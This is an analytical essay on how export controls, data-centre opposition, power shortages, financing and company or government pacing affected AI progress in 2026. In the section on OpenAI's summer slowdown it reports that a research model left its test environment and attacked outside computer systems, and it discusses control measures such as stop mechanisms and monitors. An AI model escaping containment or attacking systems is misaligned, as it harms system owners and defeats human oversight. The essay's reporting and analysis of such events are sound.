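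The case that the controls slowed China rests on costs and on what Chinese developers say. Epoch AI expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, because unstable and poorly documented software makes Chinese chips more expensive to use. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports that in January Chinese technology leaders were playing down hopes of overtaking the United States. Moonshot has since dropped a planned $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

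The controls have clearly reduced the compute in China, but they seem to have had a much smaller effect on Chinese models, which trail American ones by about four months. If Chinese models would have drawn level without the controls, the controls account for the whole gap. They account for less of it if China would have trailed anyway, and their effect exceeds four months only if China would have taken the lead.

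A better test has just begun, because smuggling, renting and distillation are all becoming harder at once. DeepSeek's researchers thought the gap could widen to nine months if distillation stopped completely. If it does widen, leaks were probably the main reason Chinese models had stayed close, but if those models keep up, efficiency explains more of their progress. Researchers should measure the gap in points as well as months, since 5 ECI points equal four months when the frontier gains 15 points a year, but only about two months when it gains 29.

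The export controls don't slow the frontier, because the leading AI companies are American. They may even have sped it up slightly, since chips that Nvidia can't sell to China are available to other customers. The controls matter more for any future decision about how fast to develop AI, because American companies with a nine-month lead could slow down for longer before a Chinese rival caught up.

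### Local opposition to data centres

Local governments in the United States adopted 173 new moratoriums on data centres in June 2026, compared with 8 in June 2025. Davis and Olson (2026), in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*, count more than 300 in total by the end of October. Another tracker listed only 128 jurisdictions at the start of August, so the totals depend on what people count. But different definitions can't explain a rise from 8 to 173 within one set of data.

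Most of the moratoriums are temporary. Aton (2026) explains in *Coming to a county near you* that officials adopt them to gain time to write standards for noise, water or power. Even so, developers now have to lobby hundreds of local governments and follow many different rules, which adds time and expense. Garimella (2026) argues in *Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash* that, for the first time in twenty years, ordinary people control something large technology companies need (land and permits).

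In July, New York became the first state to halt large new data centres. The halt lasts one year, while regulators study the centres' effect on the grid and write new rules. The Week's *Data center ban* (2026) quotes commentators who called this politically shrewd and others who thought it would deprive communities of jobs and investment. The research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted by Davis and Olson, estimates that the order has delayed nearly one gigawatt of capacity.

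Opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 American data centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025, according to Korolov (2026), in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*. In the second quarter, the same research group counted 45 projects worth $68 billion, as TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* reports. Both figures fell even though moratoriums were multiplying, possibly because developers had stopped proposing sites where they expected opposition, leaving fewer projects to block.

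These counts can also exaggerate the effect, because they include delays of a few months along with cancellations. And a developer who is considering three sites but needs only one loses little if a county rejects one of them.

Data centre construction as a whole has continued. SemiAnalysis expected the industry to add more than 50 gigawatts in 2027, with nearly half of that already at an advanced stage and $1 trillion of signed leases behind it. The capacity delayed in New York is about 2% of those 50 gigawatts. Davis and Olson conclude that opposition has caused isolated bottlenecks without seriously disrupting the boom.

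Data centre projects in one state can make up for delays in another, as Ohio shows. Campaigners there spent months collecting signatures for a ban on any data centre that draws more than 25 megawatts, but failed to get it on the ballot. *Data Centers Are Becoming A Big Problem For Big Tech* (Kuo, 2026) describes how Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease and power payments in August for an OpenAI campus in Ohio. The plan includes 9.2 gigawatts of new gas-fired power, many times the capacity that New York's order has delayed.

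Developers will find it harder to move elsewhere if the moratoriums keep spreading. People who have only heard of data centres oppose them as much as people who live near one, so developers can't count on less opposition in places without data centres.

It's also too early to see the full effect of local opposition. The largest data centres take up to two years to go from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so most of the sites that open in 2026 and 2027 had their permits before the wave of moratoriums. American nuclear output likewise kept rising for years after Three Mile Island. Continued construction in 2026 is good evidence that local opposition rarely stops a project already under way, but we can't infer much from it about how much capacity will open from 2028 onwards.

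### Shortages of power

Developers can also fail to get electricity in places that welcome them. Korolov reports that shortages of power and other constraints are delaying more projects than moratoriums. A forecaster should treat the two separately, because companies can solve a power shortage with money, for example by building their own gas plants. Money works less well against local opposition. Garimella thinks that when a developer offers a town larger incentives, residents see this as a sign that something is wrong.

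Physical shortages and human reactions often occur together. Oracle's $165 billion Project Jupiter in New Mexico has faced local opposition, permit problems and a lack of power. In Texas, so many projects wanted power from the same grid that the governor ordered an audit, a political decision that adds months to the wait for a grid connection.

Shortages can also cause opposition. Energy costs are the main reason people give for restricting data centres. Garimella says that through 2024 data centres didn't raise household electricity bills, and in some places lowered them. Korolov cites researchers who project that data centres will raise average electricity costs by 6% to 29% by 2030. Both could be right, since a grid can absorb new customers cheaply until it runs out of spare capacity.

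AI compute can grow faster than the electricity supply that powers it. Epoch AI found that the power capacity of the largest single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while its computing capacity has doubled every seven. At those rates, power grows 2.3-fold in a year and compute 3.3-fold, so each watt provides about 40% more compute than the year before. If the largest site's power supply stopped growing, newer chips could still increase its compute for a while.

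China has the opposite problem, with power for more chips than it can get. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, suggest that its huge expansion of electricity could help it narrow the gap with the United States. Until China can get more chips, the extra power seems unlikely to matter much. It would matter if Chinese chip factories caught up while American projects were still waiting for grid connections.

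### Money as an accelerator

Investors have responded to better AI by funding more of it. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In November the company sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Earlier that year, it had agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. The proceeds of the offering would cover more than five years of that rent.

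Without outside money, companies could spend only what they earn. Epoch AI calculated in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI also estimates that these five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies.

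The largest cloud companies were on course to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to the Reuters report *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). Capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year, so the bonds could pay for almost a third of it. Some of that spending would have happened without the bonds, because the companies could have paid smaller dividends or cut other projects. Still, this borrowing is the clearest case in 2026 of a reaction to AI that sped up its growth.

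The Bank of England warned in the same month that the borrowing adds to risks in the financial system. It called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. If OpenAI ran short of money, for example, Nvidia could lose a major buyer of its chips and also have to pay OpenAI's rent under the Ohio guarantee. The Bank also said share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expect. A widespread fear that funding will dry up could be self-fulfilling, like the rumour about Merton's bank.

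Epoch AI concluded in August, after studying Anthropic, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. But on 13 November, six days before Anthropic's shares began trading, SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of spending on AI chips. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) lists the reasons as slower growth in new revenue at the leading AI companies, tighter financing and delays to 5.8 gigawatts of American data centres.

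SemiAnalysis cut its AI accelerator forecast for 2027 by 19% to $627 billion, and for 2029 by 41% to $796 billion, but hardly changed its forecast for 2026, according to *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook*, in the newsletter 456X Semi-AI (2026). Most of the cut reflects lower chip prices, which are bad for Nvidia's shareholders but don't reduce anyone's compute. The amount of silicon that companies are likely to buy fell much less. SemiAnalysis had published its previous forecast only 11 days earlier, so these figures can move quickly in either direction.

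Even a severe reversal wouldn't make compute shrink, because the chips already in place would keep working. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and had 38 a year ago, so it added 62. If spending stays flat and a dollar buys 30% more compute each year, as it has in the past, the world adds about 80 units in the next year and 104 in the year after. Total compute grows 1.8-fold and then 1.6-fold, compared with 2.6-fold in the past year. If spending halved instead, compute would still grow 1.4-fold in the first year.

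### Whether compute has left its trend

The newest estimates of total compute come from Epoch AI's researchers. Besides Emberson's, these include *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) and *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li), both based on chip sales.

| Measure | Growth in a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| World computing capacity since 2022 (Emberson) | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
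| World computing capacity in one recent year (Li) | 2.6-fold | 9 months |
| Compute of the chips sold each quarter, since 2024 (You) | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| OpenAI's compute in 2024 and 2025 (Epoch AI) | about 4-fold | 6 months |

World compute is therefore growing somewhat more slowly than its average since 2022. Chip sales surged in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and have since grown more steadily. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, growth in total compute must approach the same rate. The slowdown began well before the moratoriums and financing worries of 2026, so neither can have started it.

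As far as outsiders can tell, the leading developers' compute has kept growing on trend. OpenAI went from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. In May, Epoch AI thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably each increase their compute about fourfold again in 2026. Their compute can grow faster than the world total because they are taking a larger share of it. Together they had about 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

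That can't go on for long. If they start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the whole chip industry. For compute to keep quadrupling, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI every year, starting from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already greatly accelerating economic growth.

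Compute is scarce even at the present pace. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI-generated text seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. The price of renting chips had risen by about 30% by May, much as Leicht predicted. New chips ease the shortage somewhat because they are better suited to running AI agents. Li estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year when raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

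A clearer break from the trend may come after 2027. In SemiAnalysis's new forecast, spending on AI chips grows by only about 13% a year between 2027 and 2029. If a dollar buys 30% more compute each year, the compute sold would grow about 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. Lower chip prices could raise that figure, but only a large fall would restore the trend. Such slow growth would also delay later capability milestones, unless AI could by then improve itself without more chips. The main causes would be investors' caution and AI companies' slower revenue growth, and local opposition would be a smaller one. But the moratoriums of 2026 would start to reduce new capacity at about the same time, so researchers may find it hard to tell how much each cause contributed to a slowdown in 2028.

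## What governments and AI companies did in 2026

Towns, investors and exporters affect how many chips AI companies have, but the companies and national governments decide what to do with the chips already in place. In 2026 they began to argue openly about whether to develop AI more slowly. Under Leicht's theory, people should react more strongly as AI becomes more capable, and their reaction should slow AI down. The reaction did grow quickly that year, but there is little evidence that it slowed anything, and most of that evidence comes from the companies.

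### A restricted model and a voluntary review

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations. The model was so good at finding security flaws that the company wanted them to repair software before attackers had anything similar. *The AI Policy Shift* (2026), a summary of the policy essay that Amodei published in June, presents this model as his main reason for wanting binding rules. He no longer thought it was enough to make companies disclose what they were doing.

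The restriction applied to customers, so Anthropic's staff, who had been using the model since February, could continue to use it. The restriction could have slowed development only by reducing the company's revenue, and Anthropic's annualised revenue had recently more than tripled in three months.

In January 2025 President Trump abolished the AI safety review that his predecessor had set up. By May 2026 the White House had drafted an executive order to bring back something similar, which would have given the government access to the most capable models for 90 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that Trump delayed signing it after objections from the industry, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and his former AI adviser. The order he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days.

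In early August, officials went over the details of the White House AI framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Goryachev (2026) explains in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* that companies may submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before public release. No company has to take part, so the government can't use the framework to block a model.

The choice between a 30-day and a 90-day review would have affected customers more than development. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the best public model's horizon would be about 17% below the best private model's with a 30-day review, and about 43% below with a 90-day review. Public models would still improve at the same rate, because the delay is constant. A review would slow development only indirectly, by delaying revenue or by finding a fault that takes months to fix.

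The order is still good evidence about politics. A president who disliked AI regulation brought back a kind of review he had abolished, and the industry got it cut by two-thirds before he signed the order. Both reactions came within a few weeks, so a forecaster who allowed for only one would have gotten the result wrong.

### OpenAI's summer slowdown

In July, an OpenAI research model left its test environment and attacked outside computer systems, in what became known as the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. OpenAI then slowed some of its work and, unusually, published figures on the size of the slowdown.

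The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026) summarises steps OpenAI took to restrict its own AI development. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then reopened it with many more restrictions. For about two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on its newest model intended for release. On 7 August, early evidence suggested that another model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules, and the company confined it to a more secure environment. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%.

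About 85% of that computing power went to other models, which were assigned 17.2% more chips. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of all computing power before the cut, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

This was a real slowdown for Astra and the best documented of the year, but its effect on the frontier as a whole was small. Even if the two-week stop had halted all progress at OpenAI, it would have set the company back about 0.6 ECI points at a growth rate of 15 points a year, or 1.1 points at 29. By November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

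Also in July, employees of the leading companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,386 signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. They write that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that the world may need to gain time to deal with the risks. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, since each company and country is under pressure not to do so alone. They don't yet ask anyone to slow down.

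John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. This could matter a lot if the companies are trackers in Palacio-Vera's sense. A company that would slow down only if its rivals did needs to know that they feel the same way, and now their chief scientists have said so in public. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, added that the plan would work only internationally, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

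### Amodei's case for slowing down

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process known as *recursive self-improvement*. The other was the July incident. It did little damage, but he worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

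He had changed his mind since 2023, when campaigners called for a pause and he thought researchers would have no good use for the time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant extent, so studying their dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models have the faults that researchers want to understand. He thinks an extra year or two of work on them, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

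His plan starts with independent evaluators inside each company. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), and could check whether the company was keeping its promises. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress. They would need government help to do this, because some kinds of cooperation between competitors are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

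According to the essay, as quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian countries, above all China. If democracies slow down more than that, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

Spreading a slowdown over a longer period doesn't increase the total delay this limit allows. Suppose the American lead is four months, roughly the estimate from the ECI in mid-2026. If American companies stopped work, Chinese companies would catch up in four months. If the Americans worked at half speed, it would take eight months, and at three-quarters speed, sixteen. In every case, the Americans would be four months behind their old schedule when the Chinese caught up, which is much less than the year or two Amodei hopes for.

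To gain a year, the United States would have to widen its lead over China or persuade China to slow down too, and Amodei wants both. The delay could also be longer if Chinese companies slowed down because they had no better American models to copy, but nobody knows how much longer.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that measuring the American lead in months understates the advantage. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI takes over more research, having more compute is increasingly like having more researchers, so the side with more can recover lost ground quickly. Parrack considers the serious objection that China might pool its compute when American companies can't. At nine to one, China has at most a tenth of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% at the end of 2025, so a fully pooled Chinese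 project would be about as large as one of them.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Amodei doesn't say which capabilities the lead would be in, or how a slightly better model would produce military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. This objection is reasonable for a lead of a few months in today's AI, but weaker if AI can speed up its own development, because a small lead might then grow into a large one.

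### The other companies respond

Within nine hours, the heads of three rival companies had endorsed the essay. Elon Musk, whose SpaceX now includes the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies must "pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Musk had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown. He also had business ties to Anthropic, which rents data centres from him.

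Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. If the other companies agreed to slow down without Meta, it would be free to catch up. Their lead over Meta would therefore limit how much they could slow down, just as the American lead over China limits how much the United States can.

The agreement among the rest was also vaguer than it seemed. Altman said that AI would still progress rapidly but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". That promise is hard to check, because nobody can observe how fast AI would otherwise have progressed. Amodei similarly wrote that progress would still seem fast.

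The September reaction had causes besides rising capability. An Anthropic researcher had resigned that week with a public warning, the July incident was still in the news, and the midterm elections were 51 days away. Berkowitz writes that legislators had suddenly realised they could win votes by cracking down on AI, as Leicht had expected. The employees' statement is better evidence that capability itself provokes a reaction, because its signatories complained about the prospect of automated research, which they could see developing at work.

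### Suspicion from both sides

Sacks thought the companies wanted *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. On the evening the essay came out, he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". The investor Chamath Palihapitiya likewise accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

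Karpf shares some of this suspicion, pointing out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. But unlike Sacks, who takes the suspicion as a reason to leave the companies alone, Karpf takes it as a reason not to let them regulate themselves. Both may be right about the motive, but a rule that protects the leading company could still slow AI progress, since that company is the one advancing the frontier.

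In late November Sacks made a more specific objection, which InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) quotes. Amodei had written that his proposals were aimed wholly or mainly at the leading companies. But Sacks said that a model bill Anthropic's lobbyists were handing out in Congress covered any AI model trained with at least 10^25 operations, about a hundredth of the 10^27 that a frontier model now takes. The bill also counted computation used to adapt a model after its first training, so a start-up that made small changes to a large free model might have to pay for audits and resident evaluators.

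If Sacks described the bill correctly, this is a good objection to that draft but a weak one to regulating the frontier, because Congress could raise the threshold. California and New York already use 10^26 in their frontier AI laws. Any fixed threshold will go out of date, though. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, a threshold that covers only the very largest today will also cover runs a hundredth the size of the largest in a little over three years.

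Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for much stronger measures that would force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Such a law would stop AI's advance, whereas Amodei's plan would slow it, and the industry's leaders may have preferred to offer a slowdown to avoid a forced stop. Berkowitz suggests this when he describes the September statements as perhaps the only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

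### The White House Accord

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence"). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor check it too, and have independent board members oversee the results. The signatories will also meet regularly to agree on standards.

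The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. It also doesn't limit the speed of AI development, although a company that took all four layers seriously might have to delay a model that failed a check. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks took it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

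OpenAI launched a set of more independent AI products on the day of the signing. It was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors, even though Altman had put off selling shares to the public until the company could make safety decisions with confidence. Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale in November. These companies had endorsed a slower pace but were raising money to develop AI faster. They may also need the money for safety work, but AI companies spend most of their money on compute, and investors usually expect that compute to produce better models.

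### Congress, Europe and China

Members of Congress begged Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session in September to do something about AI. By early December, Congress had still passed no law to slow frontier development. On 30 November, Amodei was still offering what he called an early outline of possible legislation. His proposals went beyond the accord. They would let the government stop a dangerous model from being trained, used or released, and would set a legal limit on how fast AI could improve AI.

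The White House proposed its own legislation, which would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator (AGORA, *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees and thinks states must be free to respond as they see fit. The disagreement affects the pace of AI even if Congress does nothing, because California and New York can act sooner than Congress. Their present laws mostly require safety plans and reports of serious incidents, which take a large company little time.

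On 27 July, the European Union amended its AI Act, the main European law on AI, and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, lending and policing. The duties will now apply from December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Some of them would otherwise have applied from August 2026.

The postponement makes it easier to use AI in Europe but does little to speed up development of the most capable models, because the high-risk duties concern what AI is used for, and separate rules cover the developers of those models. The European Commission had proposed the postponement in November 2025, when it was worried about the cost of regulation to businesses and the technical standards weren't ready, so it wasn't a response to the summer's events. The same amendment added a ban that most voters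 wanted on AI apps that make fake nude images, which took effect in December.

Berkowitz saw no sign of a similar change of mind among Chinese AI companies. The US and Chinese governments did agree to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents during a state visit to Washington in September, and Amodei welcomed the agreement. A hotline could prevent an accident from turning into a confrontation, but it doesn't slow AI development.

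ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) sets out the agreements with China that Amodei considers possible, from easiest to hardest. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. It would be harder to agree to test models before release, and harder still to agree on a speed limit for AI that improves itself. He compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with enough to deter the other. The comparison is useful but optimistic, because software research leaves outsiders little to count, unlike the missile silos that satellites could count. The cost of monitoring could therefore make an agreement worthless to both sides, as it does in some versions of Gan's model.

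### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, while Amodei was calling for a slower pace. They interviewed employees and studied internal data, and from this evidence found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled.

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. This may mean that Anthropic's earlier progress was faster than its scores suggested, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR ruled out growth in training compute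 as the cause. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Most of METR's data came from before the September essay, and the assessment ended less than seven weeks after it, so the findings don't show that Anthropic ignored its own advice. METR found no shortage of compute or data holding Anthropic back, so the company probably won't slow down in the near future unless somebody decides that it should.

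Companies also kept releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month, with much higher scores than earlier models on several tests.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised in November

Anthropic's most direct slowdown came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to meet its safety standards. Anthropic is also trying out the 14-day wait described earlier, during which its researchers may use a new frontier model for safety work but not to make later models more capable.

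According to InfoQ, Anthropic has also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it improves monitoring. It has moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security, and plans to move more than 100 others. Its researchers must now check any important new training method for safety before they build it into a model.

A six-week delay would set Anthropic back once, by about 3.3 ECI points at the recent rate if all progress stopped. The loss would probably be smaller, because the company can use the time to refine its methods. Moving staff off capabilities work could lower the growth rate for as long as they stay in their new jobs. The effect depends on how many people remain on capabilities and how easily AI can do the work of those who left.

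Anthropic did all this without a law, which partly answers Sacks's challenge. Sacks might reply that a company in the lead loses little by waiting six weeks. Also, nobody outside Anthropic knows the original schedule or whether some of the delay would have happened anyway.

OpenAI described its safeguards on 18 November, including a way for managers to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. The company also said it would pause internal training or delay a release if a model failed its safety standards, as it had done with GPT-6.1 Astra.

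On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that companies use a common measure to decide when to stop, based on *perplexity*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. On OpenAI's internal scale, which uses the logarithm of perplexity, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and later models have scored below 0.8. Researchers using a model that scored about 0.76 began to solve one open mathematical problem after another. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in research on how to train AI, perhaps as early as 2027.

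Companies would promise not to train a model beyond an agreed level until safety methods had reached a stated milestone, such as a better way of monitoring models than reading their written reasoning. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, built on this by proposing a ceiling on how far AI may surpass people, which would rise as safety research improved. They said developers should have to prove that their safeguards are good enough before crossing each threshold.

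Anyone with the model and the test text can calculate perplexity, but it mainly measures the results of the first stage of training, on ordinary text. Since 2024, companies have made large gains from a later stage that trains models to reason, and they could continue this without exceeding a perplexity limit. An agreement based on perplexity alone would therefore restrain one source of progress and push researchers towards the other.

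The two companies now accept outside evaluators and the idea that safety should determine when a model may advance, and they are sharing data on how fast their models are improving. Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026) reports that they disagree about how to measure that improvement and when to slow down. Amodei wants laws, because a single company that ignored a voluntary standard could put everyone at risk. OpenAI also supports federal rules, but it has put more effort into a standard that the industry could adopt first.

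Their main proposals would also work differently. Amodei's waiting period would delay every major model by a known length of time, whether or not the model turned out to be dangerous. OpenAI's ceiling would have no effect until a company reached it, but could then stop progress for years if the safety research proved difficult. It could slow AI far more than a 60-day wait, or not at all, depending on where the companies set it, and they haven't published a level.

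### How anyone could tell that AI had slowed down

The number of models released doesn't show whether pacing worked. Companies may have begun training the models released in November before the September essay, since it takes time to test and sell a finished model. A quiet spring in 2027 could mean that companies were holding back models while their researchers worked as fast as ever. Anthropic has already held back some new frontier models until it can better detect misuse.

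The gap between AI companies' internal models and the ones they release may soon widen. According to Parekh, Axios reported on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their most capable internal models can be safely released. The Axios report was based on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some employees want to keep future models for internal use, and others question whether to train them at all. Keeping models internal would sharply slow progress in publicly available AI but leave AI research free to accelerate. Only a decision not to train them would directly slow the frontier. One user quoted by InfoQ expected companies to stop releasing new models but keep developing them internally.

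A better test would use the date each model finished training and its scores on that date. Evaluators with the kind of access METR had could collect this data. They could also record how much compute goes to capabilities research, since OpenAI's August figures show that a cut to one model can leave the total almost unchanged. It would also help to know when staff first use each new model to build the next one, because Amodei's speed limit is meant to delay that step.

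Even good internal data could be misleading without an estimate of how fast progress would have been otherwise. Suppose AI's help with research would have raised Anthropic's progress from 15 ECI points a year to 35, but deliberate pacing held it to 29. Progress would have nearly doubled even though pacing had worked. If progress instead fell from 29 points a year to 20 because the company ran short of chips, pacing would appear to have worked even though the company had not deliberately slowed down. Records of what the company planned to do before it decided to slow down would help distinguish these cases.

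A modest slowdown would be hard to detect at first. METR's central estimate of Anthropic's recent progress is 29 points a year, with an interval of about 23 to 43, so a rate one-fifth lower would still fall within the interval. Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's report, saying that the details could help other developers go faster.

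## What forecasters assume about human reactions, and what the public wants

To tell whether anyone has slowed AI down, researchers need an estimate of how fast it would have advanced otherwise. Published forecasts could provide one, since some forecasters assume that nobody interferes and others try to predict what will happen. But many don't say which, and their questions differ in so many other ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of human reactions.

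### How surveys word the question

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 1,700 of them estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would reach this point by 2047.

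This forecast assumes that all else stays equal, but it is vague about what that means. Some respondents may have counted a ban on large training runs as a major negative disruption, while others may have thought of it as ordinary politics.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, had used the same words in their 2012 and 2013 survey. Their 170 respondents gave a median of 2040 for machines that could do most jobs as well as a typical person. In a 2011 survey, respondents assumed only that "no global catastrophe halts progress", and their median was 2050. A ten-year legal pause isn't a global catastrophe, so the 2011 respondents should have allowed for one in their forecasts. That might explain the later date, but there were only 35 of them, from a different conference.

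Grace and colleagues tried harder to exclude human choices when they asked about 39 narrower tasks, such as writing a hit song. Respondents had to count a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get an AI to do it within a year, even if no laboratory would choose to. This excludes only the laboratory's final decision to pursue the task. The answers still depend on earlier decisions to pay for the chips and research that bring a laboratory within a year of succeeding.

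In the same survey, the date for full automation of labour was much later, at 2116. Sarma and colleagues describe that milestone as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the instructions for both milestones were to "think feasibility, not adoption". Researchers were told to assume no disruption only in the question about tasks, so Grace and colleagues considered whether expected disruption explained the later date for full automation, but they couldn't tell. It seems unlikely to explain much of the gap, since the researchers would have had to expect disruption to delay full automation by about 70 years. The researchers had also just estimated when machines could replace surgeons, truck drivers and workers in two other occupations, which may have made full automation seem more distant.

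Even a small change in question format changed the forecasts a lot. Half the respondents estimated the chance of reaching a milestone by given years, and the other half estimated the year when that chance would reach a given level. The first group put a 50% chance of machines that can do every task 34 years away, and the second group put it 17 years away. Because the format alone can move the answer by 17 years, nobody could detect the effect of a two-year pause by comparing surveys.

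### Forecasts of what will actually happen

Users of forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Manifold predict whether an event will happen by a given date. If a law delays the event, those who predicted a later date do better, so users have a reason to account for human reactions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a combination of these forecasts that gave even odds of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030.

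That is 17 years earlier than the researchers' 2047. Only the researchers assumed that nothing would disrupt science, and allowing for disruption should make a forecast later, so the difference must have other causes. The sites use less demanding definitions, and their users had seen two more years of progress and may be more optimistic about the technology.

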